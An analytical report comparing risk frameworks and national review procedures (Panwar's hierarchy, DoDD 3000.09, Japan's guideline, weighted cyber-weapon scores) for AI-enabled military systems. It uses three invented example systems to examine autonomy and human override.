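An approval requirement deserves some credit. With the same link and the same ability to notice errors, it cuts wrong strikes from 3.8 to 2.0, because the system no longer attacks when the operator doesn't respond. The unit also loses a fifth of its correct strikes because they can't be approved while the link is down. But Panwar's rules rate the version with the fewest wrong strikes as high-risk and a version almost as bad as the original as medium-risk. They give full credit for an approval button and none for a veto, however well people use either.

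There is still a good argument for ignoring vetoes, because if a veto lowered a weapon's level, developers would have a reason to add one that nobody could use in time. Panwar's rule removes that incentive for vetoes, though not for approval buttons. It also removes any reward for building a good veto.

Blanchard and colleagues do treat override as reducing risk. They adapt a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which risk depends on hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. For weapons, autonomy contributes to the hazard, and nearby civilians are part of the exposure. Remote deactivation and ways to halt an attack are responses, which reduce the risk. A's veto would therefore lower its risk, but its operator's automation bias would raise it again, because over-reliance on the weapon is a vulnerability.

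This describes A better than a single level does, but it is harder to apply consistently. Two raters would easily agree that A is a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but they may well disagree about how much weight to give an eight-second veto.

### The low place of decision support

Panwar assumes that every weapon is riskier than any system that does not directly release one, so he puts all decision-support systems at levels 4 and 5. He also assumes that a person makes the decision at those levels.

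Level 4 exists partly to deal with automation bias, and he suggests that software at this level should have to explain its outputs. Since the techniques for this are still immature, he wants commanders to learn to avoid both too much and too little confidence in the software. These measures are sensible, although explanations have a mixed record, but B would stay at level 4 even if an officer approved every recommendation.

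Others hold that armed forces have to ensure that humans make the decision. The ICRC holds that commanders may use decision-support systems only if these aid human decision-making and do not hinder or replace it. Human Rights Watch's *addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) calls on states to ensure that life-and-death decisions are not "de facto automated" and that systems stay within their users' cognitive capacities. A unit can fail to meet either demand, so a rater has to check whether B's officer is really deciding.

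In the earlier invented figures, B lets through more wrong outputs per 100 than A or C but ranks lowest in the hierarchy. Panwar could reply that a wrong recommendation still has to pass through planning and launch before anyone fires. That reply would be strong if people re-examined the target at those later stages, but weak if everyone after the officer assumed that the officer had checked it.

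*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military uses of AI, also questions whether weapons are always riskier. It suggests that autonomous weapons bring serious risks of their own but may be less prone than decision support to the problems that arise when people offload decisions to software. It adds that intelligence software and software that nominates targets can make the same mistakes, with the same severity.

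That last point makes levels 4 and 5 hard to separate. Panwar counts intelligence and surveillance software as decision support, and his example of critical software is a program that suggests attack options. A program that only labelled buildings might therefore be placed at level 5. If it labelled a bakery as a weapons store and B then recommended the bakery as a target, the error would have started in the system with the lighter safeguards.

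B's level also depends on where a rater draws the boundary of the system. If the officer's approval directly launches a strike, a rater could count B and the weapon together as a semi-autonomous networked weapon, at level 3. If the unit dropped the approval step and sent B's choices straight to armed drones, B would become the decision node of a fully autonomous networked weapon, at level 2, even if the officer had been approving every choice.

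### A swarm at medium risk

Panwar tried his model on more than 25 existing systems and seven notional or generic ones, and published one example for each class of weapon. Two of the examples are inconsistent. He lists a swarm that Israel used in an operation against Hamas as medium-risk, but the American XQ-58 Valkyrie, a combat drone, is his example of armed swarms, a high-risk class. Both systems have the same five values: swarm, fully autonomous, lethal, offensive and non-nuclear.

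Panwar may have been thinking of the Israeli drones as the sensors and shooters of a larger network, since he puts them in that class. If so, he should have recorded their organisation as a network. Otherwise, the five values don't determine the level on their own, and a rater needs further information that he doesn't name. He grants that he may have got some of the values wrong. A rater should record why a system belongs to its class as well as its five values, so that others can find any mistake.

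Some weapons also fit two of the rules. Panwar gives robot sentries as an example of purely defensive weapons. A sentry that fired at people on its own would be medium-risk as a defensive weapon but unacceptable as a weapon that seeks out people. He intends the classes not to overlap but gives no rule for deciding which level applies here. The higher level is the safer choice, since his reason for banning weapons that seek out people is that they may fail to tell soldiers from civilians, and a sentry could make the same mistake.

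### Shanahan's version

The hierarchy developed further in Track II dialogues, unofficial talks where experts and former officials can discuss what governments may not be ready to negotiate. USI of India's *Panel Discussion* describes a five-member team that steered the talks under INHR, a non-profit organisation in Geneva. The team included Panwar and Jack Shanahan, a retired U.S. Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The wider group included experts from the United States, China, Europe, Russia and India. Team members presented the framework in The Hague in February 2023, at the first international summit on responsible military AI.

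Shanahan, in *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems*, credits Panwar with the original model and keeps its five levels. A and C would probably stay where they are, since he suggests high risk for a lethal, fully autonomous weapon on a single platform and medium risk for purely defensive systems. B would stay at level 4. His example of critical decision support is a generative AI model that helps plan attacks, and he says the tolerance for risk might be higher for such support than for weapons. By contrast, Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite commanders deferring to faulty AI planning advice as an example of a failure that overtrust makes harder to detect.

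Shanahan's top level is narrower. It covers weapons so dangerous that the overwhelming majority of states and militaries believe nobody should use or even develop them, permanently or for a set period. His main example is AI that replaces human judgement in the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. He doesn't include weapons that seek out people, and says other autonomous systems, even lethal ones, would normally be high- or medium-risk. A munition like A that hunted people would therefore be at level 1 for Panwar but probably at level 2 for Shanahan.

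He adds reversibility, meaning whether a weapon's effects can be undone. Jamming a radar may do no lasting damage, but a strike on a minibus is irreversible. Reversibility affects how much a missed override matters, because a crew that jams the wrong radar can stop jamming it.

Shanahan says that level 1 could include lethal weapons that learn in use and might engage targets in unpredictable ways "without any possibility of human intervention". It isn't clear whether he means the last phrase as a condition or only as a description of such weapons. If it is a condition, a working override could take a learning weapon out of level 1, which Panwar's rules would not allow. But almost any weapon with a radio link leaves some possibility of intervention, so a learning version of A might be kept out of level 1 by an eight-second veto that stops fewer than a quarter of its errors. A rater who adopts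 this wording should require evidence that people can intervene in time.

Shanahan also wants raters to consider context, including urgency, the readiness of the technology and its users, and the consequences of going without the system. This makes his version more flexible than Panwar's, but its results are harder to predict because he provides neither a full list of classes nor a rule for weighing urgency against other factors such as lethality.

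### What a simple hierarchy is for

Panwar presents his deliberately simple model partly as an aid to negotiation. He thinks UN talks have failed to reach consensus partly because delegates usually discuss all AI-enabled weapons as one category. With a list of classes, they could agree first on systems at the bottom of the hierarchy and work upwards, or debate a ban on one very dangerous class without settling the rest. Shanahan similarly hopes states can agree on a shared vocabulary and a method for assessing risk, even if a global ban remains highly unlikely.

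This is a good defence against the complaint that the hierarchy leaves out override probability. States can discuss whether to ban autonomous nuclear weapons without any test data. They would be very unlikely to share figures on how often their own operators miss errors, and even a weapon's autonomy may be hard to verify from outside. The defence is much weaker when an armed force uses the same levels to approve its own systems, because it can test its operators and doesn't have to assume whether they will catch mistakes.

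No government appears to have adopted either version, but a later Indian proposal has much in common with Panwar's. Takshashila Institution's *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (2025), a policy brief on lethal autonomous weapons, has three levels:

- **Unacceptable:** fully autonomous nuclear weapons, lethal fully autonomous weapons, and weapons that keep learning after deployment
- **High:** swarms, semi-autonomous nuclear weapons, and fully autonomous non-lethal systems
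- **Medium:** semi-autonomous weapons, and the sensors and shooters of autonomous systems

A would probably move up to unacceptable, because the brief says that human oversight should not stop a weapon from counting as a lethal autonomous one. This may not amount to a ban, since the brief also proposes limits on how such weapons may operate. Under one of those limits, weapons that can loiter for long periods should have no autonomy in engaging targets, so an operator would have to approve each of A's strikes.

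C would probably be high-risk because it is fully autonomous. It fires at missiles, not people, but the brief makes no allowance for defensive weapons. The table doesn't cover decision support, so B doesn't fit in it.

The brief requires human override for high-risk systems. People should control the whole process, from identifying a target to striking it, and be able to stop any action. C's crew can switch off the gun but could hardly control each step in the few seconds before a missile arrives.

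## National review procedures

The levels that A, B and C received in a five-level hierarchy have no official force. Governments have their own procedures for determining who must approve a system before anyone builds or uses it, and the United States and Japan have published theirs in enough detail for a rater to apply them to a hypothetical system.

### What the American directive covers

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, whether lethal or not. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides by hand. It also excludes any system that is not a weapon system, which is the exclusion relevant to decision support.

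Within this scope, the main question is whether an operator selected the target. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon is broad enough to include some homing munitions that find their target only after launch. Crews must follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that only the chosen targets are in view when the munition's seeker switches on, but the directive sets no minimum for that probability. If an officer picks out a convoy and a unit sends System A, the loitering munition, after it, the unit could argue that A was semi-autonomous on that flight, even if a bus had joined the convoy by the time A's seeker switched on.

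The directive also defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. A strike on a minibus that A misclassified as a military truck would count. Designers must reduce the probability and consequences of such engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. The directive gives no figure for "acceptable", but it lists minimum thresholds of risk and reliability among the department's research priorities, so the department evidently saw the need for numbers in 2023.

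### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must allow both its commander and its operator to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". Because the rule covers commanders as well as operators, judgement before launch counts, such as a commander's decision to confine A to a small area. The rule concerns what the design allows, so a weapon can meet it even if an officer approves every target without looking.

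Three provisions come closer to override:

- A weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator before continuing.
- The controls must show the weapon's status and give trained operators clear procedures to activate and deactivate its functions.
- The department must be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that show unintended behaviour after deployment.

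None of these provisions guarantees the operator a minimum time to act or requires evidence of how often operators succeed. They also concern stopping a weapon more than correcting a single decision. A control that recalled A might well satisfy the second provision even if the operator could not veto one strike without ending the mission.

### Who needs senior approval

The directive includes a flowchart to help officials work out whether a weapon needs senior review. Its written rules amount to five questions:

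1. Is it a weapon system of a kind that the directive covers? If not, the directive does not apply.
2. Does it have any mode in which it is meant to select and engage targets by itself? If not, it needs no senior review.
3. Do all its autonomous uses fall within an exemption? If so, it needs no senior review.
4. Does an earlier approval still cover it? If so, it needs no new review.
5. Has the Deputy Secretary of Defense waived the review? If not, senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

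The second question limits what a developer can gain by adding an approval button. If A had one mode that needed approval for each strike and another that didn't, it would still need senior review. The developer could avoid that review only by removing the automatic mode.

Operator supervision affects the third question, but only for some uses.

| Type of weapon and use | Senior review if supervised | Senior review if unsupervised |
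|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, defends a crewed platform or staffed base from sudden or massed attack, engages only objects | No | Yes |
| Autonomous, defends deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, engages only objects | No | Yes |
| Autonomous, uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming | No | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon | Yes | Yes |

Supervision therefore reduces the review required only for defence against objects. This is odd if the reason is that a person can correct mistakes, because an operator facing a sudden or massed attack has very little time to do so. In the invented figures used earlier, the crew of System C, the ship's gun, stop 6% of its wrong outputs, and their supervision helps to exempt the gun. System A's operator stops 24%, but this does not help to exempt System A. The exemption makes more sense as a judgement about the situation, since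 few civilians are likely to be in the line of fire and a ship without its gun may be lost. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is harder to defend on these grounds, because no crew is at risk and the text does not require the attack to be sudden.

An exempt weapon still needs realistic testing and a legal review, and its controls must meet the same standard. The department's guidance must also require developers to document why the weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. Commanders need specific approval to use it in a way that falls outside the exemption.

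### What the two reviews check

The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second.

Before formal development, reviewers verify that the design allows appropriate human judgement, keeps engagements within the intended limits, accounts for risks to non-targets and minimises failures. They also check the testing plans, the plans for following the department's AI principles, and a preliminary legal review.

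Before a weapon can be fielded, its capabilities, controls, doctrine and training must "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgement. Tests must have assessed its performance under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Someone must also be monitoring for changes that could cause failures, and the final legal review must be complete.

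A seeded-error test would suit this second review because it would show how many wrong targets operators reject, which is stronger evidence that they can exercise judgement. The directive does not require one. A demonstration in which operators cancel a strike on request would show that the control works, but not that they would notice a wrong target. Reprogramming doesn't fill this gap, because it prevents later mistakes but can't stop one in progress.

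The officials have to verify every item, so excellent test results can't make up for a missing off switch. How strict the reviews are depends on what the officials accept as "appropriate", which outsiders can't easily find out. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process. According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon gave campaigners against autonomous weapons a similar answer when they asked how it had used the process.

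The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any of the officials who conduct them. The waiver covers only these reviews, so on a plain reading the weapon would still need realistic tests, usable controls and a legal review. The U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would require the Secretary of Defense to give notice of such waivers.

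### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered a review of it every year. News searches up to early December 2026 found no revised text. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the Pentagon wants a new command for drones and robotic systems to begin operating by October 2027. None of the deadlines in her report is for a revised directive.

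The Pentagon may have replaced its January 2023 directive without saying so publicly. In April 2026 it approved new targeting doctrine without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, and the only public edition of that doctrine dates from 2018. A rater should treat the January 2023 directive as the latest public version and check for a replacement before relying on it.

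Without a new text, the best available comparison is between the directive and the policy that its replacement has to follow.

| Subject | Directive, 2023 | Memorandum, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment" | AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" |
| Intervention | Clear procedures to deactivate functions | Systems are "controllable" |
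| Testing | Realistic tests against an adapting enemy | Rigorous testing, with standard methods to be drawn up within 120 days |
| Approval | Two senior reviews, with exemptions | No mention of senior reviews; removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" |

The memorandum does not use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The omission may mean little, since the memorandum covers AI throughout national security and leaves weapons to the directive. But respecting the chain of command is a different standard, because a munition that strikes exactly where a general has authorised it to strike meets it even if no one could have called the munition off.

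The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". The correction can come after the harm, so a munition could count as controllable if engineers fixed its software the day after it hit the minibus. Override has to happen before an output takes effect, so a rater shouldn't accept a finding of controllability as evidence of it. The requirement is broader than the directive in one respect, because it applies to all AI that the national security agencies adopt. System B, which recommends targets, would have to be controllable even though it isn't a weapon.

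The memorandum also limits who can override a system. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier that found a dangerous fault in B could therefore warn the Pentagon but not switch B off.

Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's new targeting doctrine describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". To stop an action, the human would then have to veto or halt it instead of withholding approval, and the earlier figures for A and C suggest that this is much harder to do in time. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If so, that is the Pentagon's practice, since the directive doesn't require it.

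### Speed and its critics

The White House argues that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with undue bureaucracy, while competitors deployed autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It also claims that AI can protect troops and make operations precise enough to reduce harm to civilians, so on this view slow reviews also lead to deaths.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied this reasoning to counter-drone weapons in a memo signed on 28 September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Reviewers should finish legal reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.

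Delaying a weapon like C is risky. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten ships are waiting for the gun and each faces a 1% chance per month of an attack that only the gun would stop. A three-month review would then lead to 10 × 3 × 0.01 = 0.3 expected hits on ships. The review is justified only if it prevents more harm than that. Delay is less risky for A, at least where a commander could attack the same vehicles with a weapon that has already passed its reviews.

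Hegseth's memo speeds up safety and legal reviews, the checks that matter most for defensive weapons. A supervised gun that protects a ship from drones, for example, is already exempt from senior review, so these reviews are much of what remains. The memo also requires a signed explanation for every rejected request. Because this makes rejection more work, an overworked reviewer may approve a doubtful system, just as a tired officer may approve a doubtful target when rejecting it takes more work.

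Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona objected to the rushed update a week after the White House ordered it. In a letter to Hegseth published by Senator Gallego's office (2026), he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after such an incident, which gives adversaries a reason to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. He doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyze these risks.

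Gallego wrote before anyone had published a new text, and the memorandum does not order the Pentagon to drop any particular safeguard. His point about manipulation is still strong, because ordinary test data can't show how often a weapon will err when an enemy is trying to make it err, and tests against a skilled opponent take time to prepare. He also asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire caused by the recommendations of decision-support systems. The 2023 directive can do little about that because it covers those systems only when they are part of a weapon.

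The directive requires tests of whether a weapon's AI is robust and whether engineers can rapidly reprogram it with new data, but it leaves the detailed methods to other guidance. Some critics describe these rules inaccurately. For example, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific testing protocols for it.

Some evidence also suggests that Pentagon teams don't always follow existing guidance. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each involved in building a different military AI tool. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of them said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI. Three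 did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, and a sample of ten is too small to show much about them. Even if the auditors had picked the ten at random, the true share of projects with unaligned requirements could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

The tenets come from a 2021 memo and are not binding rules. The office that helps teach them had permission to hire ten people but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. It will be hard to speed up approvals and keep them careful if so few people know the guidance well.

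### Japan's three steps

The Japanese Ministry of Defense's 2025 *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* sorts systems by what their AI can affect. It covers machine-learning software in defence equipment, mainly prototypes, from the first concept to the end of development. It does not cover weapons that follow fixed rules, however autonomous they are.

Equipment is low-risk if the AI's output does not affect any function with destructive capability in the wider system. All other equipment goes to a legal and policy review, and whatever passes is classified as high-risk. A high-risk system doesn't have to be autonomous, since an AI that only helps a gunner aim would presumably count. The category excludes lethal weapons that work with no human involvement, because the ministry would cancel them before classifying them.

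The legal and policy review takes place before a project starts, and the reviewers include legal experts. They check whether the concept would let its users distinguish military from civilian objects, avoid disproportionate attacks and take precautions. The concept also has to allow an appropriate level of human judgement to intervene within a responsible chain of command, and it must not be a lethal autonomous weapon that operates "completely without human involvement".

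The second part alone would be easy to pass, because somebody nearly always launches the weapon, but the first part requires more. A munition that a soldier launched and nobody could recall would arguably pass the second part and fail the first, although "appropriate" is as vague here as in the American directive.

In the technical review, AI specialists then examine a high-risk project at several milestones, such as before design approval, testing and operational use. They apply seven requirements, covering human responsibility, operators' understanding, fairness, transparency, reliability, safety and compliance with the law. For the two that bear directly on override, reviewers ask whether the design allows "appropriate timing and degree of operator involvement and control", and whether it includes measures against excessive reliance on the AI.

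The word "timing" improves on the American text because it gives reviewers a clear reason to ask whether eight seconds is long enough. But the guideline sets no minimum time and does not require a measured catch rate. Its appendix suggests tools from a Pentagon toolkit, including a nine-question test of how far people trust a system, with statements such as "I understand the system's limitations". That test could reveal an operator who feels confused, but it would be a poor substitute for planting errors. The Pentagon's Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR) also lists questions about risk for project teams, but explicitly not as pass-or-fail criteria.

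Low-risk projects skip both reviews. Instead, the office that runs the project checks it against the same seven requirements. This check should still cover whether users rely on the software too much, but the office has an interest in finishing the project.

The ministry labels the guideline Version 1 and calls it a "living document" that it will update, so a rater should check for a later version. The English text is a provisional translation, so fine distinctions in its wording may not be reliable.

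### Shared principles

Other states' commitments are less specific than either procedure. Japan's Ministry of Defense notes that Britain and France oppose research and development on fully autonomous lethal weapons. It also lists the measures in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and 58 states had endorsed by December 2024. Under the declaration, which isn't legally binding, endorsing states should be able to respond when a deployed system shows unintended behaviour, for example by deactivating it, and should train its users to reduce automation bias.

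The declaration also calls for senior officials to oversee military AI with high-consequence applications, "including, but not limited to" weapon systems. Software that nominates 100 targets a shift seems to qualify. The American directive provides for senior review of such software only if it is part of an autonomous weapon, so the United States would have to meet this commitment in some other way.

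Differences in national policy wording can also cause problems in a coalition. Australia's coalition partners use three policy formulations, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. A munition that one ally has approved as allowing appropriate human judgement may not meet another's standard, even if both fly it from the same base.

### Routing the three systems

The table shows the most likely route for each system, assuming that A and B use machine learning and that C may or may not.

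| System | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| A: loitering munition | Two senior reviews | Legal and policy review; if it passes, high-risk and technical review |
| B: target recommendations | Outside the directive if it is not part of a weapon | Probably low-risk, with self-assessment |
| C: ship's gun | Exempt from senior review, but not from testing or legal review | Same as A if it uses machine learning; otherwise outside the guideline |

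The review procedure for A in the United States is clear, but the outcome isn't. The directive doesn't settle whether an eight-second veto that stops 24% of errors allows appropriate human judgement. Reviewers could approve A because the operator limits its area and flight time, or reject it because so many errors get through.

The operator of an operator-supervised weapon must be able to end engagements even "in the event of a weapon system failure", and the directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. A strikes anyway when an enemy jams its radio link, so it may not count as operator-supervised, even though its operator has a veto. This doesn't change A's route, because A needs senior review either way. But a defensive gun that a crew supervised over a radio network would lose its exemption from that review if it lost operator-supervised status.

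In Japan, system A might fail the legal review before the reviewers considered the veto. Its concept has to distinguish military objectives from civilian ones, and the target category "vehicles" does that only where there is no civilian traffic. If A passed that test, the reviewers would have to decide whether a veto that is lost when the radio link fails still allows human judgement to intervene.

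C fits the American exemption almost exactly, and a low override probability in tests would not automatically trigger senior review. A stricter reader could argue that the crew cannot intervene if nobody can use the switch in time, so C would not count as operator-supervised and would lose the exemption.

The exemption could also lapse if the crew used C against small manned boats, because it covers "materiel targets" and a boat has people aboard. The directive leaves the definition of "materiel" to a separate Pentagon dictionary. Japan has no exemption for defensive weapons, so a version of C that used machine learning to recognise missiles would go through the full procedure. The same gun with fixed rules would skip all three steps, even if it shot down more friendly aircraft.

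B is the hardest to classify. If the officer's approval launches a strike directly, B is part of a semi-autonomous weapon under the US directive. It must then meet the directive's requirements for testing and controls, but it does not need senior review as long as the operator keeps control over which targets are selected. The directive does not explain how to tell whether an officer who approves 100 targets out of 100 has kept control. If the unit removed the approval step, the combined system would need both senior reviews.

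*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole AI-enabled chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. This would bring B within the directive even if other people planned and launched the attacks. It would also greatly increase the number of systems that need testing as weapons, and officials would have to decide how far back the chain goes. It might include a program that labels buildings and the database that program draws on.

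The word "affect" in Japan's rule raises the same difficulty. B has no direct connection to a weapon, so on a narrow reading it is low-risk and its own project office assesses it. On a broad reading, B would need both reviews because its list of targets affects what the weapons destroy. The guideline refers to functions "within the system in which the equipment is included", which favours the narrow reading as long as B runs on a separate terminal. Connecting that terminal to a launcher would probably make B high-risk, even if the officer examined each target as carefully as before.

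## Weighting the two criteria against each other

The American and Japanese reviews both cover autonomy and human intervention, but neither specifies how far strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. A rater who has scored both still needs a rule for combining the scores into one decision. The choice of rule can move System C, the ship's gun, from the riskiest of the three invented systems to the safest.

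### Four rules for combining them

The simplest rule is to rank systems by autonomy and use override only to break ties, which is roughly how Panwar's hierarchy treats most weapons. Two offices that apply this rule will usually agree on the ranking, but improving a munition's veto can never move it below a less autonomous one.

A weighted score is the sum of each criterion's score multiplied by its weight. A better score on either criterion improves the total, but a good score on one can hide a dangerously bad score on the other.

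Under a minimum requirement, a system must reach a set level on one criterion, whatever its score on the rest. The American senior reviews work this way, since officials have to verify every item on their list. The weakness is that a system just below the minimum fails and one just above it passes, even if no affordable test could tell them apart.

A risk matrix uses the likelihood and severity of a harmful mistake instead. The rater uses autonomy and override to help judge likelihood, then looks up the risk level for that likelihood and severity in a grid. The other three rules leave out severity unless the rater adds it as another criterion.

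### A weighted score for cyber weapons

The most explicit recent attempt at a weighted score covers cyber weapons, which the American directive excludes. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) rates systems that a state authorises and that then choose their own targets and actions without a human approving each engagement. Its score for human control has five dimensions, each scored from 0 to 1.

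| Dimension | Weight | Earns 0 if | Earns 1 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | 0.25 | Nobody documented the system's behaviour before deployment | The documentation covers all the conditions of use |
| Predict | 0.25 | The deployer can't tell how the system will select targets | The deployer can list the possible targets in advance |
| Override | 0.30 | There is no way to abort | A designated operator can abort at any time |
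| Time | 0.10 | Actions become irreversible as soon as the deployer can see them | The deployer has hours or more |
| Audit | 0.10 | No log of individual actions survives | A body outside the unit can review the logs |

A system scores 0.5 on override if aborting depends on a channel that may be unavailable, such as a classified command link. If public reporting does not cover a dimension, the system gets the lower score.

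Nayak and colleagues give override the largest weight because the EU's AI Act and guidance from the ICRC both treat the ability to stop a system as a mark of acceptable autonomy. Neither source includes a numerical weight. Nayak and colleagues found no published study in which experts weighed these dimensions against each other, and they call their weights illustrative. They designed a panel of 8 to 15 experts to set better ones but did not run it.

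The pass mark also comes from a formula:

threshold = (1 − weight of override) × π + weight of override × (1 − 1/R)

Here π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. With π at 0.85 and R at 15, the threshold is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.933, or 0.875. This is the overall score of a hypothetical reference system that scores 0.93 on override and 0.85 on everything else. For a wholly civilian target, the threshold rises to 0.98.

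The connection to the law is looser than the algebra makes it look. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that no court has adopted a ratio of 15, and the rule of proportionality doesn't imply that such a ratio calls for an override score of 0.93. A system with perfect scores would also clear the 0.98 threshold for a wholly civilian target, although the law forbids attacking one however good the controls are. Nayak and colleagues do warn that clearing the threshold doesn't certify that an operation is lawful.

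Eleven operations that governments or security companies have attributed to states scored between 0.19 and 0.66, so all eleven failed. The highest score went to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that kept access to parts of American infrastructure for at least five years. A hypothetical defensive system with a legal review, a kill switch and audited logs scored 0.91 and passed.

The failures are much more robust than the pass. All eleven documented operations would still fail if every score rose by 0.2, but the imaginary system would fail if its scores dropped by more than 0.035. When three separate instances of a large language model scored the same cases, they gave the imaginary system 0.80 to 0.82, below the threshold. Copies of one model probably make the same mistakes, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three experts. Their scores still cast doubt on a pass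 that depended on a few hundredths of a point, and Nayak and colleagues describe that pass as the weakest claim in their paper.

The paper also states that the order of the cases doesn't depend on the weights. The imaginary system does rank first whatever the weights, but the order below it can change. NotPetya, a self-replicating program that did about $10 billion of damage in 2017, scores 0.23, and Shamoon, a 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, scores 0.22. If the weight of override drops from 0.30 to 0.15 and the other four weights rise in proportion, NotPetya scores 0.22 and Shamoon 0.24.

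### What a total can hide

In an example from Nayak and colleagues, a system scores 1 on every dimension except override, where it scores 0.60. Its total is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.88, just above the threshold of 0.875, so it passes despite falling far short of the reference on the dimension they consider most important. With no override at all, it would fail with a total of 0.70, which is still higher than the totals of all eleven documented operations, including Volt Typhoon, which scored 0.61 on override.

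They propose comparing each dimension with the reference system separately, as well as checking the total. The system with 0.60 for override then fails, because it needed 0.93. This is sensible, but it turns the weighted score into five minimum requirements. Any system that meets all five also reaches the reference system's total, so the weights no longer affect which systems pass. The total can still show whether a failing system is improving.

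Separate checks also make it easier to identify what is wrong. Nayak and colleagues write that override is the binding constraint in every documented case, but prediction scores lower than override in three of the eleven, including NotPetya. With only a kill switch added, the deployers still couldn't have predicted what those three operations would hit.

However, a check on override is reliable only if the override scale is. This scale measures whether an operator can abort, but not whether the operator would notice a reason to. System C would score 1 for override because it has a wired switch with a crew beside it. System A, the loitering munition, would score about 0.5 because its operator's veto depends on a radio link. In the invented figures used earlier, though, C's crew stop 6% of wrong outputs and A's operator stops 24%, so the scale ranks the two systems in the wrong order.

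### The three systems at different weights

The autonomy scores and override probabilities from earlier sections can go into a simple weighted score:

risk = w × autonomy + (1 − w) × (1 − override probability)

The weight *w* is the share given to autonomy. The table also includes the case where System B, the software that recommends targets, gives its officer too many to review.

| | A: loitering munition | B: target recommendations | C: ship's gun | B under heavy load |
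|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy score | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Override probability | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Risk if w = 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Risk if w = 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Risk if w = 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Wrong outputs that take effect, per 100 | 3.8 | 6.4 | 0.94 | 9.1 |

C ranks above A, and A above B, at every weight from 0 to 1 because the two criteria happen to put these three systems in the same order. A committee would still have reason to debate *w*, since B under heavy load outranks A when *w* is below 0.20.

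The last row reverses the order of the three systems, with B first and C last. No value of *w* can produce that order, because the formula does not include the error rate. C's gun makes few mistakes, though its crew stop hardly any of them. To get a number that tracks harm, a rater should multiply the error rate by the chance that nobody stops the error, as the earlier sections did, instead of adding up scores for features of the system.

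Counting wrong outputs still treats them all as equally bad. If a typical wrong shot by C did about seven times as much harm as a typical wrong target from B, the two systems would do about the same harm per 100 outputs. That could easily happen if one of C's wrong shots hit an airliner.

### Counting the same control twice

A weighted score can also go wrong by counting one fact under both criteria. With *w* at 0.5, A's risk is 0.90 without the veto and 0.78 with it, a reduction of 0.12. Suppose the rater also halves A's points for engagement because the operator can object. The autonomy score then falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and the risk to 0.68, so the eight-second veto now lowers the risk by 0.22 in total.

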